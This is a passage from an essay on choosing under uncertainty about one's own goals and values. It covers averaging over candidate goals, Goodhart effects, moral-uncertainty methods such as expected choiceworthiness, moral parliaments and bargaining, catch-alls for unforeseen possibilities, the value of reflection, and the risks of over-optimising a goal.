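- The ideal goal is among the candidates, and nothing has unfairly lowered its probability.
- The agent measures all the candidates on a comparable scale.
- If the ideal goal has diminishing returns, the agent takes them into account.

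In the original example, averaging over the goals and following the likelier one lead to the same choice, because whatever serves one goal is useless for the other. Armstrong adds a square that earns 0.7 per turn if "left" is correct and 0.5 if "right" is. Its average is 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left-hand square. A robot that follows the likelier goal stays on the left, while one that averages moves to the new square and does fairly well whichever goal is correct.

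Averaging can also set back the less likely goal. If another square is worth 1.5 when "left" is correct and −0.1 when "right" is, its average is about 0.70, so the robot goes there and does harm if "right" is correct. The risk is greatest when the candidate goals are opposites, and smaller when they only compete for the same time or money.

A common scale matters because some goals are much easier to satisfy than others. Suppose the violinist thinks there is a 20% chance that she wants a large online audience and an 80% chance that she wants to play well. An hour of work can gain her ten points towards the audience or one point towards good playing. The audience contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 per hour and good playing contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she will spend all her time on the audience. Armstrong would rescale the goals to prevent this, though he says none of the standard methods is quite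 ideal.

Armstrong thinks the condition about the ideal goal is the hardest to ensure. What people value is probably complicated, so an agent that gives higher probability to simpler hypotheses will assign the ideal goal too little probability. If the ideal goal is not among the candidates, averaging gives no protection.

The robot also can't learn anything more, though people usually can. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that when an agent can gather information about its true goal, maximising the current average is almost always worse than finding out, and Armstrong agreed. If value is proportional to time, the violinist who gives all 100 hours to music expects 51 hours' worth of value. If she could find out which goal was right in ten hours, she would have 90 hours left for it.

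### A mixture of flawed goals

Six months before Armstrong's post, Abram Demski argued in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that uncertainty about goals does not by itself make hard optimisation safe. If every candidate is somewhat wrong, their weighted average is also somewhat wrong. It may be closer to the truth than any single candidate, and so withstand more optimisation pressure before it fails, but Demski saw no reason to think it would then fail less badly.

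Demski earlier claimed that Bayesian reasoning, which starts from prior probabilities and revises them using evidence, removes the optimizer's curse. An agent who knows that errors vary as much as true values will halve every score and will then get, on average, what she expects. But this works only if her prior is right. If the errors are really three times as large as she thinks, she will expect about 5 from the best of 1,000 options and get about 1.

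According to Demski, she needs calibration, meaning that no simple rule such as "take a third off any estimate above 90" would systematically improve her estimates. Bayesian learning does not guarantee calibration, but an agent can acquire it by comparing past estimates with results, so it is a realistic aim for someone who makes thousands of similar decisions. A family that buys two houses in a lifetime can't learn much this way. The same is true of anyone whose search keeps turning up options with higher scores than any she has tried, because she has no record of how accurate her estimates are at that level.

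Bayesian guarantees usually depend on realizability, the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those the agent is considering. Suppose the violinist considers only two hypotheses, that she enjoys two-thirds of evenings in company or that she enjoys one-third, when in fact she enjoys half. Each good evening doubles the odds in favour of the sociable hypothesis, and each bad one halves them. After 100 evenings, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the numbers of good and bad evenings will differ by at least ten, which would make her at least 1,000 to 1 confident in a false hypothesis. Later evenings may make her equally sure of the other one, and more evidence doesn't help because she isn't considering the true hypothesis.

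Demski thinks realizability is unrealistic for anyone reasoning about the whole world, because the reasoner is a small part of that world and cannot contain a complete model of it. There may not even be a single utility function that captures what a person prefers. The *AISC team report* (2023), from an AI Safety Camp project, accepts that averaging would be optimal for an agent whose beliefs captured all the available information about its goals. But choosing the prior is difficult, and updating it takes too much computation in practice.

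Even when the true goal is on the list, an agent that maximizes the average may choose an option that does nothing for it. A goal's probability determines the rate at which the agent will trade it for other goals, but doesn't guarantee it a minimum score. Suppose the true goal has a probability of 0.4, two false goals have 0.3 each, and each goal scores options from 0 to 1. An option that scores 1 on the true goal and 0 on the others averages 0.4. An option that scores 0 on the true goal and 0.7 on both of the others averages 0.42, so the agent chooses it.

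A weight above one half on the true goal rules this out. If that weight is w, the agent could get an average of at least w by choosing the true goal's best option. An option worth nothing by the true goal can average at most 1 − w, which is less than w. Whatever the agent chooses must therefore be worth at least 2 − 1/w by the true goal. With a weight of 0.6 the guarantee is one-third of the maximum, and with 0.9 it is about 89%. These are worst cases, and Demski points out that candidates that have high probability because they fit the same evidence will tend to agree about a good deal.

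One commenter expected such agreement to prevent most disasters. If a plan scored badly on even one plausible candidate, the agent would have good reason to ask before going ahead. The true goal wouldn't have to be on the list, as long as any plan that scored badly on it also scored badly on some candidate that was. Demski replied that asking has downsides, so at some point the agent will stop asking and act, and the other candidates' scores may then outweigh the bad one. The candidates agree on familiar plans, but a very wide search will also cover unfamiliar plans, where they disagree more. Some of those plans will score extremely well on most candidates and terribly on one.

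### Steep losses

Armstrong replied that the threshold of one half applies only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If losing some important thing entirely would be very bad by the true goal, the average will reflect that, and the agent will tend to preserve some of it. Suppose the violinist gives music a probability of 0.7 and her friends 0.3, and her friends are what really matters. They get no time if value is linear in hours, but if it grows with the square root of hours, they get about 15 hours, which provides 39% of the value that all 100 hours would have.

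Demski preferred not to rely on an assumption about resources, and mentioned another way of combining the candidates, which is to raise each goal's utility to the power of its probability and multiply the results. In this case the violinist would maximise

x^0.7 × (100 − x)^0.3

She then does best by giving 70 hours to music and 30 to her friends, even if the value of each is linear in the hours spent. Any division that gives either goal no hours scores zero, so she will never abandon either one.

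The two proposals are similar. The logarithm of this product is 0.7 log x + 0.3 log(100 − x), and whatever maximises the product also maximises its logarithm, so multiplying the goals is the same as averaging them on the assumption that each has logarithmic returns. Demski's rule therefore applies steep losses to every candidate goal, including any that really are linear.

Armstrong was also less worried about realizability. He defined the desired utility function as the result of a specified process for working out a person's preferences, so a large enough set of candidates would include it by definition. This resembles defining reflection so that it never misses anything. However, somebody still has to specify the process and carry it out.

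### Averages and worst cases

A more cautious agent might ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose lowest score across the candidate goals is highest. Suppose three goals are equally likely, and a job in an orchestra scores 9, 9 and 2 on them while an office job scores 4, 4 and 3. This worst-case rule favours the office job, since 3 is more than 2, although the orchestra job averages 6.7 and the office job only 3.7. Averaging can also rule out an option because of one very bad score. If the orchestra job scored −100 instead of 2 on the third goal, its average would be about −27, and an agent that averages would refuse it.

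*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2021) compares the two rules in a model with three kinds of feature. Some features add value in proportion to their amount. Others are necessities, and losing any one of them reduces the first kind's contribution to zero. The rest are harmless until they become negative, but then quickly become disastrous, because a feature with value v carries a penalty of e^−v. The agent has a list of candidates for each kind and knows how many of them are real, but not which.

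If two of ten suspected necessities are real, losing one of the ten reduces the value the agent gets from everything else by a fifth on average, so it will accept the loss only for an improvement of more than 25% elsewhere. If a possible source of disaster falls to −10, the penalty is about 22,000. Even a 1% chance that this feature matters lowers the average by about 220. Doubling or halving that chance would barely change what the agent does. Armstrong infers that the agent can be imprecise about the numbers as long as every feature is on the list and in the right category. An agent that mistook a necessity for an ordinary good might trade it away and end up with nothing.

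An agent following the worst-case rule won't risk losing any feature that might be necessary, however unlikely that is. Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion such features, only one of which is really necessary, and the agent treats losing any of them as if it were certain to be losing that one. The rule can also do great damage if one of these features is already missing. The worst case is then that everything of the first kind is already worthless, so the agent will give up nearly all of that value for a minute chance of restoring the missing feature.

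Anyone who favours the worst-case rule presumably has a reason, such as a belief that some losses would be far worse than they look. Armstrong argues that we can include that reason in the average, as a larger penalty or a higher probability, and then weigh it against other considerations. He admits that he hasn't fully proved this, and that people may mislead themselves by being too clever when they estimate trade-offs, in which case a cruder rule might be safer in practice.

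A reader of *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* pointed out that the argument for averaging may fail against an opponent. Suppose a driver must cross ground where an enemy has laid a limited number of landmines. If the driver can't predict where they are but knows the enemy placed them to do the most harm, the sensible plan is to assume the worst possible placement and choose a route on that basis, perhaps partly at random. This looks much more like the worst-case rule than averaging. The same reasoning would apply to a family buying a house from an estate agent who has learned the family's checklist, but not to a violinist who is merely unsure what she wants.

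Armstrong concedes that combining candidate goals cannot account for features they all omit. If an agent's goal mentions only economic output and human survival, no way of combining those two will make the agent care about human happiness. The worst-case rule has the same limitation, since it takes the minimum over the candidates on the list.

### Uncertainty about morality

Philosophers have developed the same procedure for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They call it maximising expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for doing it according to a given theory. A person averages each act's choiceworthiness over the theories she finds plausible, weighting each theory by her confidence in it, and chooses the act with the highest average.

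William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend the procedure in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), mainly by arguing that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other kind. It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7.

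Their other example is Sophie, who is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If only factual doubts counted in her decision, she might have to work hard to find out which kind of doubt she had before ordering dinner, which seems bizarre.

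The argument requires the theories' verdicts to be measured on one scale. Bets can be compared in money, but there is no agreed way to compare how wrong it is to break an absolute prohibition with how bad it is to lose some welfare. Without a common scale, a theory can dominate the average just because the values it assigns are large. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor who is almost certain that she should save a child from malaria, but thinks there is a tiny chance that a religion is true on which another charity saves souls from eternal damnation. If saving a soul is given a high enough value, giving to the other charity has the higher average value. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

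Rescaling prevents this, but it can make the choice between two options depend on a third. Suppose the violinist scores each option from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best, and gives music a weight of 0.6 and her friends 0.4. The conservatory is worth 10 for music and 0 for her friends, and teaching near home is worth 0 for music and 10 for her friends. After rescaling, the conservatory wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Then someone offers her an office job worth −20 for music and 5 for her friends. The office job is now the worst option for music, so teaching's music score rises from 0 to 0.67 and its weighted average rises to 0.8, while the conservatory's average stays at 0.6. The offer has made her prefer teaching to the conservatory, even though she would never take the office job.

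### A parliament of goals

Perhaps a person should choose through imagined bargaining instead of averaging over the goals. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives even a majority a reason to make concessions. The person actually does whatever got the most votes, so she never has to act on a view she finds very unlikely.

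Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrate welfare matters too, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. If she follows the likeliest theory, she orders the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect both averaging and the parliament to lead her to the curry. Few delegates like it best, but none strongly objects to it.

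Newberry and Ord think the parliament is better than averaging at finding compromises. Suppose one option is worth 1 by the first of two theories and 0 by the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a compromise is worth 0.4 by each. One of the extremes always averages at least 0.5, so averaging never chooses the compromise. Many people would choose it, but a coin toss between the extremes is better by both theories, since it is worth 0.5 on average by each. Armstrong's robot similarly did better by committing than by shuttling. If the compromise still seems better, the most likely explanation is that 0.4 is too low a value for it. At 0.7, averaging would choose it whenever neither theory had a probability above 70%.

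A parliament can also be inconsistent. With three equally likely theories, two may rank A above B, two B above C, and two C above A, the pattern that cost the tenant £300 in rents and removals. Its verdict may also depend on how the person groups her decisions. In an example that Kaczmarek and colleagues take from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One of her theories gives much more weight to the choice about killing, and the other to the choice about money. If she considers the choices together, each theory can decide the one it gives more weight to, but no such trade is possible if she takes them separately. She can't decide everything in her life at once, so Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that she group together whatever she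 is capable of deciding now.

Their own proposal is a marketplace in which each theory owns a share of the person's money equal to her confidence in it. They start from Jane, who is 60% confident in a theory that rates deworming pills five times as highly per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% confident in one that rates soup kitchens five times as highly as the pills. If she gives d% of her fortune to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the expected choiceworthiness is

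0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Under averaging, she should therefore give everything to deworming, just as the violinist with linear values should give all her time to music. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60 to 40. The marketplace produces that split because neither theory has anything to offer the other.

When the theories can gain from a deal, the model uses the mathematician John Nash's solution for bargaining between people, which maximises the product of the parties' gains relative to having no deal. In another example, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. Giving her whole fortune to a fertility charity is worth 10 by the first theory and −10 by the second, and giving it to a contraception charity is worth the reverse. Giving it all to malaria nets is worth 3 by both. Without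 a deal, half the money would go to each of the first two charities and the effects would cancel out, so the solution is to spend everything on nets.

Averaging gives the same answer here, but the methods diverge if Jane becomes 70% confident in the theory that favors creating happy people. Under averaging, she then gives everything to the fertility charity, which scores 4 compared with 3 for nets. Under the marketplace's rules, she gives it about 34% and spends the other 66% on nets. Changing the units affects only averaging. If we return to equal confidence and multiply all the numbers of the theory that opposes creating people by ten, she gives her whole fortune to the contraception charity under averaging. The bargain doesn't change, because every product is ten times as large and their ranking stays the same. The marketplace therefore avoids fanaticism and doesn't need a common scale.

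Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already examined a version that raises each theory's gain to the power of that theory's probability, the same form as the product Demski mentioned for candidate goals. They tentatively judged it inferior to at least one version of averaging, but did not think the matter was clear-cut. Ignoring units also has a drawback. Sometimes the numbers in a theory are large because a great deal really is at stake, and a method that never compares the stakes can't allow for that.

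None of these methods gives any influence to a theory that Jane hasn't thought of. It has no weight in the average, no delegates in the parliament and no money to spend in the marketplace. If the theory implies that she should save a wetland that a developer is about to drain, the wetland will be gone before anyone can take the theory into account.

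## Allowing for values you have not thought of yet

Jane can't give weight to a moral theory she has never thought of, but she can suspect that she has missed one and allow for it. So can anyone who averages over a list of possible goals and doubts that the list is complete. Such a person expects awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility or value she hadn't thought of before. She can represent what is missing with a catch-all, a placeholder in a decision problem for possibilities she can't yet describe. To use the catch-all in a calculation, she has to give it a probability and a value, and it isn't obvious how she could know either.

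### Experiences nobody can imagine in advance

People often decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like to be a parent. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that neither choice can be rational on that basis. To compare the options, people need a value for each outcome. That value depends on what it feels like to have a child of their own, which nobody can know beforehand.

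Paul compares a prospective parent to Mary, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a colourless room, where she has learned all the science of colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Paul adds that until then, Mary can't know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her.

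Paul calls an experience like Mary's epistemically transformative. An experience can also be personally transformative, meaning it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example of an experience that can be both.

If Paul is right, more reflection may not help HungryTurtle's violinist. If she has never had a close friend, she can't find out how much she would value one by imagining it.

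Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that such experiences radically change what a person can know, but deny that they make rational choice impossible. Paul assumes that a prospective parent can list the relevant outcomes but doesn't know their values. Steele and Stefánsson think she doesn't know all the outcomes either.

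Her awareness can grow in two ways. It grows by expansion if she discovers a further possibility, such as a kind of tiredness, new to her, in which she can still function reasonably well. It grows by refinement if she discovers a new respect in which familiar possibilities differ. For example, she may realise that how sociable her child is will affect how much she enjoys other people's company. Steele and Stefánsson represent her decision like this:

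| | E₁ | … | Eₙ | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a parent | p(E₁) | … | p(Eₙ) | p(??) |
| Remain childless | c(E₁) | … | c(Eₙ) | c(??) |

E₁ to Eₙ are the circumstances she can describe, and each cell contains the outcome of one option in one of those circumstances. The last column is the catch-all. She also knows that her descriptions of the other outcomes are rough and may leave out something that matters to her.

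The extra column can reverse a decision. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), discuss a policy-maker considering solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. She would prefer to go ahead in every circumstance she can describe, but nobody has tried this on the necessary scale, and she thinks it could go badly wrong in ways she hasn't imagined. If she gives those possibilities enough weight, she can decide against it and still maximise expected utility.

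We can infer from her decision that she gives the catch-all a low value. But someone who hasn't made up her mind can't use this inference, because she needs the value to decide.

### Deferring to a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she ask how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would value the outcome. They call their principle Awareness Reflection:

v(f(E) | v⁺) = v⁺(f(E))

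Here f is an option, E is an event (possibly the catch-all), v is her present value function, and v⁺ is a value function she might have once her awareness has grown. According to the principle, if she supposes that greater awareness alone will lead her to value an outcome at −50, then on that supposition she should value it at −50 now.

Usually she won't know which value function she will have, so she has to average over the possibilities:

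v(f(E)) = P(v₁⁺) × v₁⁺(f(E)) + … + P(v_z⁺) × v_z⁺(f(E))

This formula holds under the following conditions:

- She is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change.
- She doesn't expect her probabilities for the events, including the catch-all, to change.
- Exactly one of the value functions on her list will turn out to be hers, and they all use the same scale as her present one.
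- She doesn't mind which of them she ends up with.

The reason for deferring is easiest to see with beliefs. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, someone is deciding whether to go to the beach. She gives sunshine and cloud a probability of 0.4 each, and leaves 0.2 for weather she hasn't thought of, which might turn out to be mist. Suppose she expects that once she has thought of mist, she will raise that 0.2 to 0.3. She has no reason to distrust her more aware self, so she should raise it now. If she doesn't, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that she will accept but is certain to lose money on overall.

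The principle doesn't require her to defer to a later self who has become more aware but also more gullible, and Steele and Stefánsson accept that it may rarely apply. If an experience would also change her fundamental values, they advise her to consider only those future selves who would be more enlightened. She then has to decide which changes of mind would be enlightening. The same difficulty arose in distinguishing Effie's corrected opinion of army life from Franklin's mere change of taste.

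Suppose the violinist is choosing between practising as hard as she can and holding back. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the outcomes she can describe, in which practising hard is worth 10 and holding back is worth 8. She gives the other 0.1 to the catch-all, which covers the possibility that something she hasn't thought of turns out to matter. In that case, she thinks a more aware version of herself is equally likely to value having practised hard at −50 or at 10, which averages −20. She expects the good and bad surprises from holding back to average 0.

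| | Outcomes she can describe (0.9) | Catch-all (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise as hard as possible | 10 | −20 | 7.0 |
| Hold back | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |

She should hold back, even though practising hard is better in every case she can describe. She doesn't need to know what the surprise would be, only how she might feel about it. But a small change in either of her estimates would reverse the advice. If she valued the catch-all at −17 instead of −20, or lowered its probability to 0.09, she should practise hard. The advice therefore depends on how good her reasons are for these two numbers.

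### Where the numbers could come from

Orthodox Bayesians hold that a person's probabilities must always cover every possibility, so she must give a probability to a catch-all for those she hasn't thought of. Many philosophers have doubted that there is a principled way to do this, because she doesn't know what the catch-all contains and so can't compare it with her evidence. Several writers have therefore proposed changing the orthodox theory to avoid catch-alls.

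De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that no change is necessary. In one of her examples, someone who has heard of novels and poetry but not short stories receives a wrapped book. If she knows that the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor a poetry collection. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that the true theory is one nobody has yet formulated. Named possibilities can be harder to judge than the unnamed remainder. A person with no training in physics can't assess supersymmetry any better than she can assess "some other theory".

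De Canson holds that awareness growth is always refinement, in which a person learns to tell apart possibilities that her probabilities already covered. Steele and Stefánsson use a catch-all only for people who suspect they are missing something, but they too regard reasoning with one as fairly ordinary. For example, someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies.

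De Canson's argument concerns probabilities, so it helps with the 0.1 more than with the −20. The person with the wrapped book may be nearly certain that it is neither a novel nor poetry and still have no idea whether she will enjoy it.

The violinist also needs a reason to give the catch-all a different value for each option. If it were worth −20 whatever she did, it would lower both totals equally, and practising hard would score 1.8 higher. In a model that Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published in 2017, every unknown consequence has the same value, whichever act leads to it. Vierø's *Lost in objective translation* (2022) relaxes this assumption, because people may reasonably expect better surprises from some acts than from others. For example, someone might expect pleasant surprises from introducing AI into radiology and unpleasant ones from introducing it into warfare. Viagra came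 from a pleasant surprise, a side effect that researchers discovered while testing the drug sildenafil for a different purpose.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at similar decisions in the past. They build on work by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who assume something like Murphy's law for interventions in the environment: unexpected consequences are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson would draw finer distinctions. In career changes, for example, the unexpected may be moderately good about as often as it is moderately bad.

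The violinist has made few such decisions herself, but she can ask other people. Suppose she talks to twenty former students who practised as hard as they could. Two of them found that something they had never considered mattered a great deal, and they now rate that period of their lives at −50 and 10. These answers would give her the numbers in the table, a probability of 2/20 and an average value of −20. But they depend on only two people. If the unhappier one had answered −30, the average would have been −10, and practising hard would have been the better choice. Once she hears what surprised them, she can add it to the outcomes she can describe, and their experience is then only indirect evidence about whatever would surprise her next.

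She has another reason to expect worse surprises from practising hard. Anything she values but has left out will probably need some of her time, and the more she practises, the less time remains for it. The same mechanism is behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which the features a goal leaves out fall to their minimum. This is a reason to give practising hard a lower value than holding back, but she can't work out from it whether the difference is 2 or 20.

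If she has no such evidence, she could fall back on how much she likes surprises in general. Karni and Vierø interpret the value of the unknown in roughly this way. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Paul thinks someone in this position can rely only on the value of discovery itself. That makes some sense for an arts festival, where part of the appeal is finding unfamiliar artists. Steele and Stefánsson consider it a last resort, and it would be a poor guide for the violinist, since her taste for surprises has little to do with whether she will miss having friends.

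Paul's objection is weaker against someone who asks others how the new experience turned out than against someone who tries to imagine it. Mary can't imagine red, but if nearly everyone who leaves a colourless room is glad to have seen red, she has some reason to expect to be glad too. Paul could reply that transformed people may be glad only because their preferences have changed. New parents might then be like Fernando after he retires, and their approval wouldn't show that a childless person is missing something by her own standards.

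*Beyond Uncertainty* takes a person's basic ends as given, so its catch-all stands for unforeseen circumstances that she will judge by those ends. It can cover a value she already has but has overlooked, like the restaurant owner's evenings at home, but it doesn't clearly cover an end she would have to acquire.

A catch-all also can't help someone who doesn't suspect anything is missing. Steele and Stefánsson accept this, but they think people can learn when to be suspicious, because gaps tend to appear in decisions that are unusually new or complicated. The violinist has never lived any other way, so she could take that as a warning sign even if she has no doubts about her plans.

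### What reflection is worth

The violinist can try to find out what is in the catch-all instead of guessing what it is worth. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility should never refuse free information that may bear on her decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

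The proof compares choosing now with choosing after learning the answer to some question. Someone who chooses now must keep to one act whatever the facts turn out to be, but if she learns the answer first, she can pick the best act given that answer. She could still pick the same act every time, so on average she can't do worse by learning first, and she does better if some answer would change her mind. Effie would gain in this way by choosing at thirty instead of twenty.

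The post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion clearly false. For the theorem to hold, the information must be free, and getting it must not affect how well the acts turn out. A reader choosing a detective novel shouldn't look up the murderer in each one first, even if the answers are free.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a theorem about values that is similar to Good's theorem about facts. In their model, a person begins with a rough description of an act, A, and gives it a single value. When she refines it, she notices two versions of the act that she hadn't distinguished before, and gives each its own value, u₁ and u₂. London and Mohseni compare the unrefined act to a bundle that someone buys without knowing exactly what is inside.

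Let q be the probability that A would take the first form if she chose it without refining it. Her present value for A should then equal the value she expects to give it after reflection:

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

The theorem is that refining an act that now looks best has positive expected value. The argument is short:

1. Before refining, she can choose only the bundle, which is worth the weighted average of u₁ and u₂.
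2. After refining, she can choose the better version, or some other act if that is better still.
3. The better of two values is always higher than their weighted average, unless the two are equal or the average gives all the weight to the better one.
4. She is uncertain in a way that makes exact equality infinitely unlikely, and she gives both versions some probability. She therefore expects to gain.

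Suppose the violinist values a career in music at 10 and her best alternative at 9. She then notices that a career in music could mean playing solo or in an ensemble. Before thinking it through, she expects one to be worth 14 and the other 6, but she doesn't know which. If she pursued a career in music without working this out, she would be equally likely to end up with either, so the average is 10. If she works out which is better and chooses it, she gets 14, so reflection has gained her 4.

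London and Mohseni's own example is of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. Each thinks the only options are to share it or fight over it, and considers these equally good. After some reflection, the arborist realises that he wants the seeds and the baker realises that she wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits them both.

Refinement can settle conflicts within one person in the same way. If the violinist is torn between music and her friends, she might think of forming a quartet with them. If that is better for both her music and her friendships than anything else she has considered, she can choose it without deciding how much each matters. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery is possible under certain conditions, but not that it is likely.

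Their main theorem assumes that reflection has no downside. They also consider a case where each refinement loses her a fixed amount of value and the expected gains shrink towards zero. She should then continue as long as the next expected gain is larger than the loss. For example, if successive refinements have expected gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and each loses her 0.8, she should refine three times, for an expected net gain of 7 − 2.4 = 4.6. In practice she would have to estimate each gain before making the refinement.

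A less obvious assumption is that she can choose between the versions she discovers. Suppose she realises instead that her career will be worth 14 if she likes her colleagues and 6 if she doesn't, but she can't choose her colleagues or find out in advance what they will be like. Her career is then still worth 10 on average, so the distinction has gained her nothing.

Whether the theorem helps someone with a mistaken goal depends on the kind of mistake. London and Mohseni explain that their results arise because people can make the commitments they already endorse more precise. If the violinist cares about friendship but has never worked out what that implies for her career, reflection may correct her plans. But if she doesn't care about friendship at all at twenty and will care a great deal at forty, she may reflect at twenty and find nothing to correct.

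The agent who gave up beauty for happiness is an even harder case. She might distinguish two versions of an act, one that leaves a valley beautiful and one that leaves it ugly. If both produce the same happiness and use the same resources, she values them equally. She is certain that she won't change her mind about this, so the theorem's assumption about uncertainty fails, and the distinction has no value to her. London and Mohseni recommend treating a utility function as a provisional hypothesis. That is good advice, but their theorem supports it only for people who already think their values might need revising.

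### When the catch-all is too vague to use

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, doubts that catch-alls can guide people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, impartially. The argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
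2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding is that coarse, partly because we are unaware of so much.

Impartial altruism therefore gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other. DiGiovanni supports the third premise by pointing to past discoveries that reversed judgments about which acts do good. For example, campaigns against eating beef seem to help animals, but people who give up beef partly switch to eating smaller animals, which spend more days in bad factory-farm conditions per calorie. Anyone who has seen several such reversals should expect more.

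An earlier post by DiGiovanni (2025), *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes giving each option a set of expected values, one for every reasonable way of filling in the details. One option is better than another only if it does better on all of them. The violinist's decision shows how hard this standard is to meet. Suppose she considers any value from −40 to 10 reasonable for the catch-all if she practises hard, and can't justify choosing one. The expected value of practising hard then ranges from 5 to 10. Holding back is worth 7.2, which lies inside that range, so neither option is better.

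DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the unknown benefits outweigh the unknown harms is no reason to think that they cancel out exactly. If they did, the catch-all would be worth 0 for both options, and practising hard would win by 9 to 7.2. The possibilities that occur to us are also a biased sample, because we tend to notice the ones that interest us. For instance, a violinist who spends her time with musicians will hear more about what music could bring her than about what she could do without it.

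This vagueness also weakens the case for reflection. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. Someone who assigns the catch-all a range of values may therefore have no guarantee that free information is worth having.

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values. A person can still have reason to be honest or compassionate. DiGiovanni also thinks we can trust our judgment when we understand how an act produces its effects and have a record of success in similar cases. Many personal decisions meet these conditions. Thousands of people have trained as musicians, and the violinist can find out how their lives went. Someone who plans to live in a way that nobody has tried has much less evidence.

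Replying to DiGiovanni, West (2026) argues in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that people often miss a consideration because they haven't had time to work out what follows from facts they already know. For example, a campaigner may know that people replace beef with chicken and that chickens are small, but not have worked out that the switch means more animals are killed.

West treats deliberation as a series of estimates of how much better one act is than another. A rational person can't predict whether her next estimate will be higher or lower than the present one, or she would already have changed it. But she may be able to predict how much her estimates will move. Let v be her current estimate and R the total squared movement she expects from further thought. Then the probability that unlimited thought would reverse her decision is at most

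1 / (1 + v²/R)

If R is 1 and one option leads by 3, the chance of a reversal is at most 10%. The violinist's lead is only 0.2, so the limit is 96%, which is too high to be reassuring. West would estimate R from how much her estimates have moved so far, assuming that she tends to think first of the considerations that seem most important to her. The chess program Stockfish uses a similar rule and searches for longer when the best move it has found keeps changing.

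A commenter objected that chess programs judge positions well because their training covers so many games that new positions resemble old ones, whereas decisions about the future may not resemble anything in our experience. West agreed that estimates of R deserve some scepticism, and had already acknowledged that if people keep discovering considerations that transform their judgments, the chance of a reversal may stay high however long they think.

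The rule is least reliable for someone who has never questioned her goal. A violinist who has thought about her plans every month for ten years can count how often she changed her mind. One who has never thought about them has no changes to count, and could easily mistake that for stable judgment.

A person also can't learn new facts just by thinking more. West's campaigner already knew everything she needed, but a ten-year-old who has practised every evening since she was four doesn't know how other children spend their evenings, and she would have to take some off to find out.

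## Pursuing the goal less hard

A person who can't find out what her goal leaves out can keep the goal but search less hard for ways to achieve it. *Don't Over-Optimize Things* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) gives an example of why this might help. Alice, an executive, is late for a meeting in a nearby city. She asks her assistant, Bob, to get her there as fast as possible, expecting him to work out whether a taxi or a train is quicker.

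A taxi would take 90 minutes and the train 100, but Bob keeps looking. A helicopter from the nearest helipad would take 65 minutes, and a driver willing to speed could make the journey in 60. Speeding to the helipad and flying from there would take 57. Paying a landowner to let the helicopter land closer should bring the trip under 55 minutes. Bob eventually plans to clear the street for a private jet, so that Alice can parachute onto the hotel roof strapped to an instructor.

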